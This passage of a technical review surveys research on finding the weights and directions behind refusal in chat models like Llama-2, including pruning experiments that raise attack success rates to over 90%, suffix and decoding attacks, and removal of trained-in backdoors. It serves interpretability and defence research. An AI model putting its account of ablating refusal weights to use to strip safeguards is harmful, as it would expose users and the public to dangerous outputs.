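The utility data determines which weights count as needed for other tasks. Wei and colleagues used Alpaca-Cleaned, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and filtered out pairs containing safety-related phrases. The filter keeps refusals out of the utility data, but it probably also removes harmless discussions of crime or drugs, which may leave the weights that handle them unprotected. Orgad and colleagues protected weights using the same filtered collection and found this sort of damage. Their pruned models kept most of their general ability but refused more harmless questions about financial advice. The choice of safety data also matters. Li and colleagues found that the set of safety-only weights changes with the safety dataset.

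### Orthogonal projection

Set difference doesn't work for directions, because two directions can partly overlap without being the same. Wei and colleagues use projections instead. Let Π^s be the matrix UUᵀ built from ActSVD's top safety directions, and Π^u the same for the top utility directions. Since Π^u keeps only the part of an output along the utility directions, I − Π^u, where I is the identity matrix, discards that part. The piece they remove from the weight matrix is

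ΔW = (I − Π^u)Π^s W

and the edited matrix is W − ΔW. Because ΔW can only produce outputs at right angles to the protected utility directions, the edit leaves the part of every output that lies along those directions exactly as it was.

In the toy layer, the top safety direction is (0.47, 0.88) and the top utility direction is (0.92, 0.38). Subtracting the part of the safety direction that lies along the utility direction leaves (−0.24, 0.59). The edit measures how far an output extends along (0.47, 0.88) and subtracts that multiple of (−0.24, 0.59). For the first safety token, whose output is (3, 4.5), the distance is 5.38 and the new output is (4.32, 1.32). Output 1 rises from 3 to 4.32, even though the edit is meant to remove part of the output.

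This can happen because the product of two projections is generally not a projection. Applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, but applying (I − Π^u)Π^s twice in the toy layer gives only 0.41 times the result of applying it once. The product is a projection only if the order of the factors doesn't matter. That holds, for example, if each safety direction either lies within the space of the utility directions or is at right angles to it.

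A true projection would scale the leftover direction to length 1, giving (−0.38, 0.92), and remove the part of the output along it. The table compares the options by how much each changes the outputs, as a share of the outputs' energy.

| What the edit removes | Change on safety tokens | Change on utility tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The top safety direction | 99% | 57% |
| ΔW | 40% | 23% |
| The direction (−0.38, 0.92) | 41% | 11% |

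The true projection disturbs the safety outputs as much as ΔW does, but does half as much damage to utility. ΔW does more damage because it affects any output with a component along the safety direction, and the utility outputs have a large one. The toy layer probably exaggerates the difference because it has only two outputs, and Wei and colleagues tested only ΔW. Still, their results may understate how well directions can separate refusal from ordinary ability.

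### The 2024 experiments on Llama-2

Wei and colleagues chose the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models because Meta had published the weights and trained the models extensively for safety. They drew their calibration samples from 7,220 prompt-refusal pairs and 45,874 ordinary instruction-answer pairs.

They measured ASR on their 100 AdvBench test prompts under three conditions. Without an attack, the model received the prompt in its normal format, including a system prompt (the developer's general instructions), and gave one reply. In the suffix attack, they dropped the system prompt and added text optimised to weaken refusals. In the decoding attack, they dropped both the system prompt and the chat markup, sampled five replies and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful.

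They measured ordinary ability by average accuracy on six tests: two of common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), two of science knowledge (ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA), one of yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and one that tests whether one sentence follows from another (RTE). They tried many combinations of thresholds and treated accuracy above 0.5 as reasonable. A selection of the best results follows.

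| Model | What they removed | ASR, no attack | ASR, suffix | ASR, decoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.10% of weights | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 7B | Up to 6 directions per matrix | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 13B | 0.93% of weights | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
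| 13B | Up to 120 directions per matrix | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 13B | Up to 120 directions, protecting fewer utility directions | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

Separating safety from utility helped. Removing the top safety weights destroyed all measurable ability, while removing the safety-only weights eliminated most refusals and left some ability intact. Wei and colleagues conclude that removing these regions "compromises safety while only mildly impacting utility".

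For single weights, "mildly" understates the damage. The edit that raised the ASR to 0.92 lowered accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51, but guessing scores about 0.375, so the model kept only about two thirds of its above-chance score (0.135 of 0.205). The edit that raised the ASR to 0.70 kept about three quarters. Removing the 0.86% set caused no measurable loss, but the model still refused 94% of the harmful prompts when not under attack.

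The claim fits the directions better, at least in the smaller model, where an ASR of 0.71 came with almost no loss of accuracy. The paper's headline figure is 2.5% of the ranks, but six directions, or 0.15%, did as well as 96. The separation was worse in the 13B model. Edits that kept accuracy at 0.60 or more gave an ASR of only 0.30 to 0.41 without an attack, and the edit that reached an ASR of 0.91 lowered accuracy to 0.52.

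The ASRs call for some caution because phrase matching counts gibberish as a successful attack. All six accuracy tests ask the model to choose between given answers, so a model could do fairly well on them and still answer a harmful request with nonsense. Wei and colleagues also don't describe using separate prompts to choose between threshold combinations, and picking the best of many results on the same test tends to make a method look somewhat better than it is.

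Later work makes it unlikely that incoherence explains the whole effect. Orgad and colleagues, who include two of the researchers from the 2024 paper, used SNIP scores on refusals to remove refusal weights from newer Llama and Qwen models. They chose the thresholds with StrongREJECT, a classifier that scores a reply highly only if it gives specific, relevant information, so an empty reply scores low even if it isn't a refusal. The edited models gave harmful answers coherent enough for the group to use as calibration data in its main experiments. However, the group found that the 2024 procedure damaged general ability somewhat more than their own way of removing refusals, which deletes far fewer weights.

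Even when removing a safety-only set of weights breaks refusal, fine-tuning may also be able to break it by changing other weights. Wei and colleagues found that freezing high-scoring safety weights did not stop fine-tuning from weakening refusals.

### Recognising a harmful prompt is a different job

Wei and colleagues compared set difference with probing, a common way of locating information inside a model. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions and recorded the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention layers. For each head, they trained a linear classifier on five sevenths of the data to tell the two kinds of instruction apart, and tested it on the rest. They then removed the heads with the most accurate classifiers, varying the number from 10 to 300.

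About half of the heads gave accuracies above 0.95, and the lowest accuracy was 0.78. The 13B model's 1,600 heads were similar, with a minimum of 0.74. Almost all heads seem to contain information about harmfulness, so high accuracy does little to identify the heads that matter. The task may also have been too easy, because the harmful and harmless instructions came from different collections and a classifier could tell many of them apart by topic or style.

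At any given level of accuracy on the ordinary tasks, removing heads raised the ASR less than removing a safety-only set did. Part of the reason may be that each head in the 7B model has about two million weights, so removing one is a blunt change. But a model can also represent harmfulness in places that play no part in refusing. Orgad and colleagues computed separate weight sets for refusing a request, detecting whether it is harmful, explaining why it is harmful and answering it, and found that the four sets were largely disjoint. Refusal may still depend on recognizing harm, because each set excluded the weights for ordinary tasks, which probably included much of the reading ability that the four jobs share.

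### Where the two sets overlap

To find where safety and utility overlap most, Wei and colleagues compared the top 5% of weights in the safety and utility rankings for every layer of Llama-2-7B-chat. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The index peaked sharply in some layers and was generally lower in MLP layers than in attention layers. Comparing the top 100 safety and utility directions gave the same pattern. Wei and colleagues suggest that MLP layers encode more differentiated behaviours.

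When the safety set and the general set are equally large and have a Jaccard index of J, removing their shared weights leaves (1 − J)/(1 + J) of the safety set. So a safety-only set will contain more weights from MLP layers than from attention layers of the same size because the two sets overlap less in MLP layers. The finding that safety-only weights are more common in MLP layers would not be independent of the finding that overlap is lower there.

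For directions, matrix shape may account for a little of the difference. Two of the three MLP matrices in each block of this model have 11,008 outputs, while the attention matrices have 4,096. The expected similarity between two random sets of 100 directions is about 0.009 in the larger space and 0.024 in the smaller one.

Ponkshe and colleagues doubt that directions can separate safety from general ability. They retrained aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the weight changes that lay along the top directions of the original alignment training. If those directions were specific to safety, removing this part should have reduced harmfulness without reducing mathematical skill, but both declined. Mathematical skill declined faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness declined at about the same rate.

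They also compared the weight changes produced by training on useful, harmful and safe answers. The changes from harmful and safe training were not the pair that shared the most directions in any of the five models, and sometimes they shared the fewest, even though both concern the same behaviour.

These results are compatible with those of Wei and colleagues because the two studies asked different questions. Wei and colleagues asked whether an edit can damage existing refusals without damaging much else, while Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether harmful learning happens in different directions from useful learning. A few output directions could be enough to break refusal even if training on harmful answers changes the weights along the same directions as training on mathematics. In that case, projections would help find a weak point but would not help filter harm out of retraining.

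### Ratios of scores

Si and colleagues find weights behind harmful answers with a ratio of Wanda scores, which could also replace the subtraction in a search for refusal weights. In the toy layer, the ratio is highest for the third weight in each row, so it selects W_13 and W_23. Ablating those two weights changes the safety outputs by 58% of their energy and the utility outputs by only 9%, which is much better than the result from set difference. The ratio keeps W_23 because it depends on how much higher the safety score is than the utility score.

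But a ratio ignores how large the two scores are. A weight with scores of 0.03 and 0.01 gets the same rating as one with scores of 30 and 10, even though deleting the first would change almost nothing. In a real matrix, many of the top-rated weights could have little effect on any text.

Si and colleagues built their data from each model's own replies to a range of prompts. They labelled the replies with a safety classifier and a list of refusal phrases, grouped similar replies into 32 clusters and took examples from each. They cut replies off at 50 tokens because differences in length had made pruning worse.

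Their results on Mistral-7B suggest that the ratio alone did not separate the two kinds of weights. The simplest version used it to prune 3% of the weights uniformly in one pass. Unsafe answers fell by about half, but the model's score on a ten-point test of general conversation dropped from 8.07 to 2.70. The full version prunes one component at a time, recalculates the importance scores and explores several sequences of deletions. At each step it favors models that predict safe replies well and unsafe replies badly. It removed about the same share of weights, nearly eliminated unsafe answers and kept the conversation score at 7.13. Much of the improvement therefore came from checking the effect of each deletion and adjusting the next one, which neither a ratio nor a set difference does.

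### Difference sets between two patches

Zhao and colleagues apply set difference to changes in the weights. They train a model on harmful answers to make those answers less likely, and call the resulting change in every weight a "safety patch". Separately, they train the model to make the same answers more likely, which produces an "over-safety patch" that weakens refusals and so reduces needless ones. They compute SNIP scores on each patch and keep the weights that rank highly for the safety patch but not for the over-safety patch.

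The subtraction separates stronger refusal from weaker refusal, not refusal from general ability. To protect general ability, Zhao and colleagues keep only a random part of each patch, following earlier findings that a model often needs only a small share of the changes made in retraining. The final patches therefore contain many randomly chosen weights alongside the selected ones.

On Llama-2-7B-chat, adding the combined patches reduced the average success of four attacks on unseen prompts from 21.0% to 7.5%. Refusals of harmless prompts on one test fell from 8.0% to 3.3%, and average performance on general tasks stayed at about 40.4%. When the weights that ranked highly for both patches were used instead, as a test of the selection, the attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time and the model refused 6.7% of the harmless prompts. The difference set did better, but only by about three points on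 each measure, and most of the safety gain did not depend on it.

The patches also changed different parts of the model. The important safety weights were mainly in the MLPs of the middle layers, and the over-safety weights were mainly in attention and in the lower layers. Zhao and colleagues link the location of the over-safety weights to earlier work suggesting that models refuse harmless prompts because they attend too much to sensitive words.

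### Learning the separation directly

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains an on/off switch for each attention head or neuron instead of ranking these units by a formula. The model's own weights stay fixed. During the forward pass, every switch is fully on or off. A jump between the two has no useful gradient, so the backward pass treats the switch as if it varied smoothly, a trick called the straight-through estimator. A penalty on the number of active switches keeps the selected part small.

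Training all the switches together accounts for interactions, which SNIP and Wanda leave out. Yu and colleagues report that removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general capability.

They used the same approach on backdoors, behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They trained two sets of switches at once, one for the backdoor and one for normal behaviour, with a penalty for overlap. Removing the backdoor part, 0.42% of the model, cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of general ability. Refusal separated less cleanly than this artificial behaviour, as one would expect if refusal shares more of its weights with ordinary language.

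The extra power makes the results harder to interpret. A SNIP or Wanda score is computed on the intact model, and an ablation then tests it. If the switches are trained on the effect of turning parts off, a successful ablation is a less independent test. Removing the chosen parts may break refusal efficiently even if the model doesn't normally use those parts to refuse.

### Not every behaviour separates

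Orgad and colleagues also used their version of set difference to look for weights that serve only factual knowledge, because its success with safety would mean little if it could find a removable set for any behaviour. It failed to separate those weights from the rest, although it could greatly reduce harmful answers by deleting about 0.001% or less of a model's weights.

The researchers also compared models at different stages of training by deleting progressively more weights and plotting the loss of harmful answers against the loss of general ability. Harmful behaviour is separable if the deletions sharply reduce harmful answers before they sharply reduce general ability. Chat models trained for safety showed this pattern more strongly than the pretrained models they came from. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, the separation disappeared when the researchers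 disabled refusals. Across a series of OLMo-3-7B versions, a separation that did not depend on refusal appeared only when training began to reward preferred answers over rejected ones.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training makes harmful answers depend on fewer weights, which are easier to separate from the rest. They acknowledge that without a controlled experiment it is hard to distinguish the effect of safety training from that of more training in general. They also measured harmful answers, not refusals, so whether safety training makes the weights behind refusal easier to separate is still an open question.

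## Whether one method finds the same weights on different data

A safety-only set comes from one body of harmful prompts. The criterion of convergent identifiability requires that harmful prompts from another source lead to much the same weights. Wei and colleagues drew several samples but did not compare the resulting sets. In a study presented at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Li and colleagues made this comparison for four published methods.

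### Ten datasets and four methods

Li and colleagues built ten datasets for SNIP and Wanda, each with 128 harmful prompts paired with refusals cut down to their opening verdict. The first came from AdvBench, as in the 2024 study, and the other nine from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of questions and answers labelled by type and severity of harm. For these nine, they used only the most severe level and mixed several types of harm in each sample. They then scored the weights of four chat models (the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and kept the top few percent in each weight matrix.

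They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of weights in all ten sets divided by the number in at least one. This extends the Jaccard index from two sets to ten.

The other three methods use larger or different units:

- SafeNeuron scores whole rows and columns by how much the model's internal representation of a harmful query changes without them. It keeps those that rank highly on every query in the dataset.
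- NLSR trains LoRA matrices to make a model safer, simplifies them and keeps the 20% of their entries with the largest magnitudes.
- SafeLayer looks for a run of consecutive layers in the middle of the model.

| Method | Unit | IoU of the ten sets | IoU after subtracting the utility set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
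| NLSR | Entry of a LoRA matrix | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |
| SafeLayer | Layer | No result | No result |

The ranges for SNIP and Wanda cover different models and thresholds, and the threshold matters more than the model. With SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat, the IoU rose from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%. With Wanda it rose from 0.57 to 0.72. The 13B model gave nearly the same figures. Across five AdvBench samples drawn with different random seeds, the results had standard deviations of 0.01 or less.

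NLSR's IoU of 0.01 on Mistral-7B may be weak evidence about where refusal is. LoRA stores a change to a weight matrix as the product of two smaller matrices. Swapping two columns of the first and the matching two rows of the second leaves the product the same but moves all of their entries to new positions. Two training runs could therefore change the model in exactly the same way and still have a low IoU. Li and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

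SafeLayer locates the layers behind refusal in two stages, first roughly and then exactly, and only the rough location was stable across datasets. The first stage compares the model's internal outputs for pairs of harmless queries with those for pairs of one harmless and one harmful query. The difference between the two kinds of pair starts to grow in the middle layers, and Li and colleagues saw this pattern with all ten datasets. The second stage scales the weights in a block of layers and counts how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. The original code for counting refusals was not available, and neither keyword matching nor a GPT-4 judge reproduced the published count for the unmodified Llama-2 model. With the GPT-4 judge, three different sets of requests also pointed to different layers, with peaks in Llama-2 at layers 16,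 20, 24 and 29.

### What an IoU of 0.29 means

Li and colleagues describe the overlap as low to moderate and conclude that the methods seem to find "dataset-specific patterns rather than universal safety mechanisms". The numbers for SNIP and Wanda support a weaker conclusion.

One comparison is with chance. If two sets each contain a random fraction q of the weights, they share about q² of all weights and together cover about 2q − q², so

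expected IoU ≈ q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

Two random sets, each containing 1% of the weights, would have an intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.005. For ten such sets, the expected number of weights in all of them is practically zero. An IoU of 0.29 is therefore far above chance.

A ten-way IoU is also a strict measure. Adding another set can shrink the intersection or enlarge the union, but never the reverse, so the IoU can only fall or stay the same. Suppose each dataset selects 100 weights, of which 80 are always the same and 20 appear with no other dataset:

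| Number of datasets | Weights in all sets | Weights in at least one set | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 120 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 80 | 180 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 80 | 280 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 80 | 1,080 | 0.07 |

The IoU approaches zero even though the core of 80 weights never changes. SNIP's result for the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-chat could therefore come from a stable core that makes up 80% of every set, or from one that makes up only 31%, if each of the other weights appears in nine of the ten sets. For Wanda's 0.57, the core could make up anywhere from 60% to 93% of each set. The core's exact size within these ranges can't be determined from the ten-way IoU alone.

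The overlap among all ten sets is a lower bound on the overlap between any two of them. Two sets of equal size with an IoU of 0.29 share 45% of their members, so any two of the SNIP sets share at least that much. Any two of the Wanda sets share at least 73%.

Random sets are an easy comparison, however, since two safety sets could overlap more than random ones just because both include weights that matter for any text. The overlap between safety and utility sets is a harder comparison. In Wei and colleagues' work on the same model, the top 1% sets for safety and utility shared 37% of their weights, which is an IoU of 0.23. Every pair of SNIP safety sets overlapped more than that. The margin could be small, and the comparison is rough because Wei and colleagues ranked weights within rows and Li and colleagues within matrices. Still, it suggests that the SNIP sets share more than just the weights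 for general language ability.

IoU also counts a weight as a full disagreement if it ranks just inside the top 1% on one dataset and just outside it on another, even though its score has barely changed. This may partly explain why larger sets overlap more, if a smaller share of their members lies close to the threshold.

For anyone who wants to protect refusal by freezing weights, the union of the sets may matter more than their intersection. The union of SNIP's ten top 1% sets can contain at most 2.8% of the weights, so a developer could freeze every weight selected with any of the datasets and still have more than 97% left to train. Li and colleagues note that SafeNeuron and SafeLayer reported that freezing preserved safety, whereas Wei and colleagues did not find this.

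### Random variation and subject matter

A method can select different weights on two datasets because each dataset is a small sample, or because the datasets are about different things. Li and colleagues' data contain some evidence on both explanations.

They plotted how the IoU fell as they added datasets one at a time, using SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B with the utility set subtracted. When they began with the method's original dataset and then added the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples, the curve seemed to level off, and the last sample lowered the IoU by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last lowered the IoU by 23.7%. The final value is the same because intersections and unions don't depend on order. The first curve levelled off because the later samples all came from one source and were very similar, so it showed agreement only within that source. They saw the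 same pattern with other methods and models.

The IoU for all ten datasets was 0.19, but most of the shortfall from 1 was there before the source changed, when the datasets all came from PKU-SafeRLHF and had nearly the same average meaning. If the 23.7% is a relative drop, like other percentages in the paper, those nine samples had an IoU of about 0.25. SafeNeuron may be especially prone to this variation because a neuron has to rank highly on all 200 queries, so a single unusual query can exclude it.

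To test the effect of subject matter directly, Li and colleagues built datasets that each covered one type of harm. The five used for SNIP and Wanda covered cybercrime, drugs, threats to national security, human trafficking and violence. The researchers used an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged these lists for each dataset. They then checked whether pairs of datasets with more similar averages also led to more similar sets of weights.

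| Method and model | Correlation between similarity and overlap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP, Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.51–0.55 | 0.10–0.13 |
| SNIP, Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.67–0.68 | 0.03 |
| Wanda, both models | 0.74–0.77 | 0.01 |

All the correlations are positive, but five datasets make only ten pairs. SNIP's results on the smaller model could easily be due to chance. The other p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the usual calculation treats the pairs as independent, but each dataset appears in four of the ten. SafeNeuron had enough data for twelve types of harm, which make 66 pairs, and the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

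Eswar and colleagues found a clearer grouping with a different kind of score, layer-wise relevance propagation, which they used to select the rows of Qwen3-8B that push the model towards complying with harmful requests. The IoU was 0.445 between the rows for hate and crime, 0.287 between those for medical and legal requests, and at most 0.13 between the two groups. Llama-3.1-8B showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Because the score subtracts each row's rank on matching harmless prompts, shared vocabulary is a less likely explanation than in Li and colleagues' test. Eswar and colleagues predict that one edit based on both hate and crime prompts should make a model refuse both, but they have not tried it.

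If a model uses partly different weights to refuse different kinds of request, a good score should select different weights for them, but it would then fail the criterion of convergent identifiability. That criterion is reasonable for finding one region that protects against everything, but less reasonable for testing whether a score is accurate.

### Why subtracting the utility set lowers the overlap

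The IoU fell for every method when Li and colleagues subtracted the utility set. Some of that fall is arithmetic, so it doesn't by itself show that safety-only weights are harder to find than safety weights in general.

Suppose two safety sets of 100 weights share 60. Their union has 140 weights, so the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. Now suppose the utility set contains 40 of the shared weights and 5 of the unshared weights in each safety set. Subtracting it leaves 20 shared weights and 35 unshared ones in each set, so the union has 90 weights and the IoU falls to 20/90, or 0.22. The remaining weights are as stable as before, and the IoU falls because the subtraction removes 40 of the 60 shared weights but only 10 of the 80 unshared ones.

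This happened in the study, because Li and colleagues subtracted the same utility set from all ten safety sets. If the utility set had contained equal shares of the shared and unshared weights, the IoU would have stayed the same. It fell, so the utility set must have contained a larger share of the shared weights. This is expected, because a weight that scores highly whatever the text will score highly on all ten harmful datasets.

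The size of the fall also gives a minimum for how much of the core the utility set contained. The union can't grow when weights are subtracted, so if the IoU falls from J to J′, the core must have lost at least a fraction 1 − J′/J of its members. For Llama-2-7B-chat, this gives:

| Method | IoU before | IoU after | Share of the core that was also in the utility set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, top 1% for safety and utility | 0.29 | 0.20 | At least 31% |
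| Wanda, top 1% for safety and utility | 0.57 | 0.31 | At least 46% |
| SafeNeuron | 0.62 | 0.16 | At least 74% |

For SafeNeuron, the minimum was at least about two thirds in all four models, so most of the neurons it selected on every harmful dataset were also selected on ordinary instructions.

Li and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that safety and utility are entangled in the model's weights, and these minimums support that. The lower figures also matter to anyone who wants a safety-only set, because they describe the weights that person would use. With SNIP at 1% for both thresholds, only a fifth of the weights that appeared in at least one safety-only set appeared in all ten. The overlap would probably have been even lower if Li and colleagues had drawn a new sample of ordinary instructions each time instead of using one fixed sample, because the utility set would have changed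 too.

### Two readings of Wanda's higher overlap

Before subtraction, the sets of weights that Wanda finds on different data overlap about twice as much as SNIP's. This may be because Wanda measures the same thing with less noise, since 128 short examples should give better estimates of its activation norms than of SNIP's gradients.

Alternatively, Wanda may depend too little on the data, because the size of each weight is the same on every dataset. In row 1 of the toy layer, the first weight is twice as large as the second, so the second can outrank it only if input 2 has more than twice the norm of input 1. In each row, the same weight scores highest on the safety tokens and the utility tokens. If the sets contained only those weights, their IoU would be 1, but they would provide no information about refusal.

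Some evidence supports this second reading. Eswar and colleagues found that a version of Wanda that scores whole rows gave almost the same ranking on two collections of ordinary text, and they attributed this to weight statistics that don't depend on the data. The large overlap between Wanda's core and the utility set also fits this reading. SNIP's formula also includes the size of the weight, but its gradients vary much more from one dataset to another.

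However, Wanda's scores must depend partly on the data. If weight size alone decided the ranking, the safety and utility sets would be identical whenever their thresholds were equal, and subtracting one from the other would leave nothing. A set did remain, and its IoU of 0.31 was still higher than SNIP's 0.20. Wanda's overlaps also had the strongest correlation with subject matter, but a correlation measures only how regularly the overlap changes with the topic, not how much. Overlaps that varied only between 0.80 and 0.82 could have a correlation just as high.

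The calibration data may have made Wanda look more stable too. The norms are computed only over the response tokens, which here are a few standard words of refusal, and Li and colleagues describe the refusals as largely uniform in meaning. The prompts still affect the activations through attention, but much of the text used to compute the ten sets of norms was nearly the same. Scores could then be consistent across datasets because they were high for the weights involved in writing "I'm sorry". Calibrating on whole refusals, which mention the subject of the request, would be a harder test.

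So a high IoU is weak evidence for Wanda. It shows that the score isn't mostly noise, but not whether the overlap comes from refusal, standard wording or the size of the weights.

### What low overlap leaves open

Li and colleagues say their study examines how consistent the methods are and does not refute the effects that earlier researchers got by changing the selected weights. A method could select different weights on different data and still find ones that affect refusal, if refusal depends on several sets of weights and changing any one set is enough to break it.

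They suggest several explanations for the lack of convergence. The parts of a model responsible for safety may be spread out and may vary with the input. There may be a region with no precise boundary, which would fit a stable core surrounded by weights that the method finds only some of the time. Or other neurons may take over when some are frozen. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations or rule out that a better method would find a stable region.

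The paper also lists several limits. The study tested four methods on public, mostly English datasets and moderately sized models from 2023 and 2024, the largest with 13 billion parameters. IoU measures only whether the same units appear in each set, so it cannot show whether two different sets have the same function inside the model.

A set of neurons can also be useful without being the only one that would work. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects neurons with a linear classifier that tells harmful prompts from harmless ones by their activations, then trains only those neurons to improve refusals. It combines harmful prompts from three collections, which makes the result less dependent on any one of them. The neurons selected in the original models were also effective in ten versions that had since been fine-tuned for purposes such as medicine, finance and Korean. Retraining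 these neurons lowered the average attack success rate from 53.8% to 0.8%. This doesn't show that the neurons were responsible for refusal beforehand, because training can give neurons a new role.

Li and colleagues leave the link between overlap and behaviour to future work. One could test it by ablating only the weights that SNIP selects on all ten datasets and, separately, an equal number that it selects on only one or two. If only the first ablation broke refusal, that would suggest that refusal depends on the shared weights and that the differences between datasets are mostly noise. If both broke it, refusal would depend on more weights than SNIP finds with any one dataset.

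## Whether different methods agree, and which find weights that matter

A method that chose the same weights on every dataset could still disagree with other methods. Two methods can agree by choosing the same weights, by choosing weights in the same layers, or by choosing sets of weights that have the same effect on refusal. One kind of agreement doesn't guarantee another. For example, two sets could both change refusal without sharing any weights, or only one might have an effect even though both are in the same layers.

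In the broadest comparison, Eswar and colleagues tested seven ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. Two of them, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients, trace an output back to the rows that produced it, and a third averages the ranks from those two. The other four use the average size of a row's weights, the average size of its output (mean activation), the sum of its Wanda scores, or a random order. They did not test SNIP, and they tested Wanda only on ordinary text, so their results on refusal cover neither method.

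### The same weights

On ordinary text, the rankings formed two groups. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.88 between Wanda and mean activation, and 0.65 between LRP and integrated gradients. It was −0.58 between Wanda and integrated gradients, so rows that ranked high under one tended to rank low under the other.

To test which group was right, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows. If a ranking is good, zeroing these rows should do little harm to the model. The unedited model had a perplexity of 10.6.

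| Ranking | Rank correlation between 8 and 128 calibration samples | IoU between selections from two text collections | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, summed by row | 0.9998 | 0.99 | 360,000 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.94 | 140,000 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.65 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.77 | 98 |
| Average of LRP and integrated gradients | 0.945 | 0.75 | 66 |

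The two most stable rankings caused by far the most damage. LRP was less stable, and switching the calibration text from Wikipedia to general web pages changed about a fifth of the rows it selected, but the perplexity was similar (732 instead of 830). Wanda and mean activation both favour rows with large weights and large inputs, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

However, this was not a fair test of Wanda, which was designed to compare weights within a row. Here, rows from the whole model were ranked against each other, and a row's Wanda score can be high because of a scale that has no effect on the model's output. The result also varied between models. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the 10% of rows that Wanda ranked lowest left the perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while zeroing those ranked lowest by LRP, integrated gradients or their average raised it to between 36 and 57.

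Eswar and colleagues also report that Wanda ranked weights backwards in two models, because zeroing the 30% it scored highest gave a lower perplexity than zeroing the 30% it scored lowest. In Qwen3-8B, the perplexities were 9.7 million and 19.5 million respectively. A model is useless at either perplexity, so the difference means very little. Random rankings also showed this reversal in four of the five models.

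Averaging LRP and integrated gradients gave the lowest perplexity in four of the five models. Eswar and colleagues argue that the rows on which the two methods disagree carry an even stronger signal. When they zeroed only the rows in LRP's lowest 30% but not in integrated gradients' lowest 30%, perplexity in Llama-3.1-8B was 28, compared with 66 for the average. But the two sets share about two thirds of their rows, so only about 10% of the model's rows are in LRP's set alone. Zeroing 10% by the averaged ranking gave a perplexity of 16. The apparent advantage could therefore come from zeroing fewer rows, and they don't mention correcting for this.

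For refusal, LRP and integrated gradients mostly picked different rows. Both were used to find rows that push the model towards complying with harmful prompts more than with harmless ones. Across four chat models and five kinds of request, the top 1% of rows from the two methods had an IoU of 0.03 to 0.06, so each set shared between 6% and 11% of its rows with the other. That is more overlap than chance would produce, since two random sets would have an IoU of 0.005.

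Relative to chance, the two methods agreed more about refusal than about ordinary text. Eswar and colleagues contrast the low IoU for refusal with an IoU of about 0.5 between the methods' lowest 30% on ordinary text. This contrast is misleading because larger sets overlap more by chance, and random sets of 30% would have an IoU of 0.18.

### The same layers

LRP and integrated gradients disagreed about which rows to rank highest, and sometimes also about which layers those rows were in. For prompts about hate in Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's top rows came from the last third of the layers, while 40% of those from integrated gradients came from the first third. In Qwen3-8B, both methods favoured early layers.

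LRP's top rows show a slight preference for the MLPs. In Llama-3.1-8B, 77.6% of them came from two MLP matrices, the gate and up projections. These contain two thirds of all the rows in the model, so a random selection would take about 67% from them. In Qwen3-8B the figures are 69% for LRP and 63% for a random selection. Eswar and colleagues cite the 77.6% figure to describe refusal as concentrated in the MLPs, but the differences from a random selection are too small to support that description.

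Qi and colleagues used ESI to map whole models. In dense models, where every token passes through all the weights, the highest scores were in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices, which produce the information that attention passes between tokens. The MLPs in those layers also had many high-scoring weights. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many MLPs, called experts, and the highest-scoring weights in these models were in the experts of the late layers.

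The map shows the total score for each part of the model, so parts with more weights tend to rank higher. This may partly explain why experts outrank attention, since experts hold most of the weights in a mixture-of-experts model. It doesn't explain why late experts outrank early ones, because each layer typically has the same number of expert weights.

The number of weights also can't explain the result for value matrices, which hold only about 2% of the linear-layer weights in Llama-3-8B. Four attention heads share each value weight in that model, so changing one weight can affect the output through all four heads, and its gradient may be large for any behaviour. A map of the same scores on ordinary text would show whether the pattern is related to safety, but Qi and colleagues do not provide one.

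Some methods roughly agree on the middle layers. Experiments with safety patches pointed to middle-layer MLPs, and in the first stage of SafeLayer, differences between harmful and harmless queries started to grow in the middle of the model. The agreement is only rough because the middle third of a 32-layer model still contains billions of weights.

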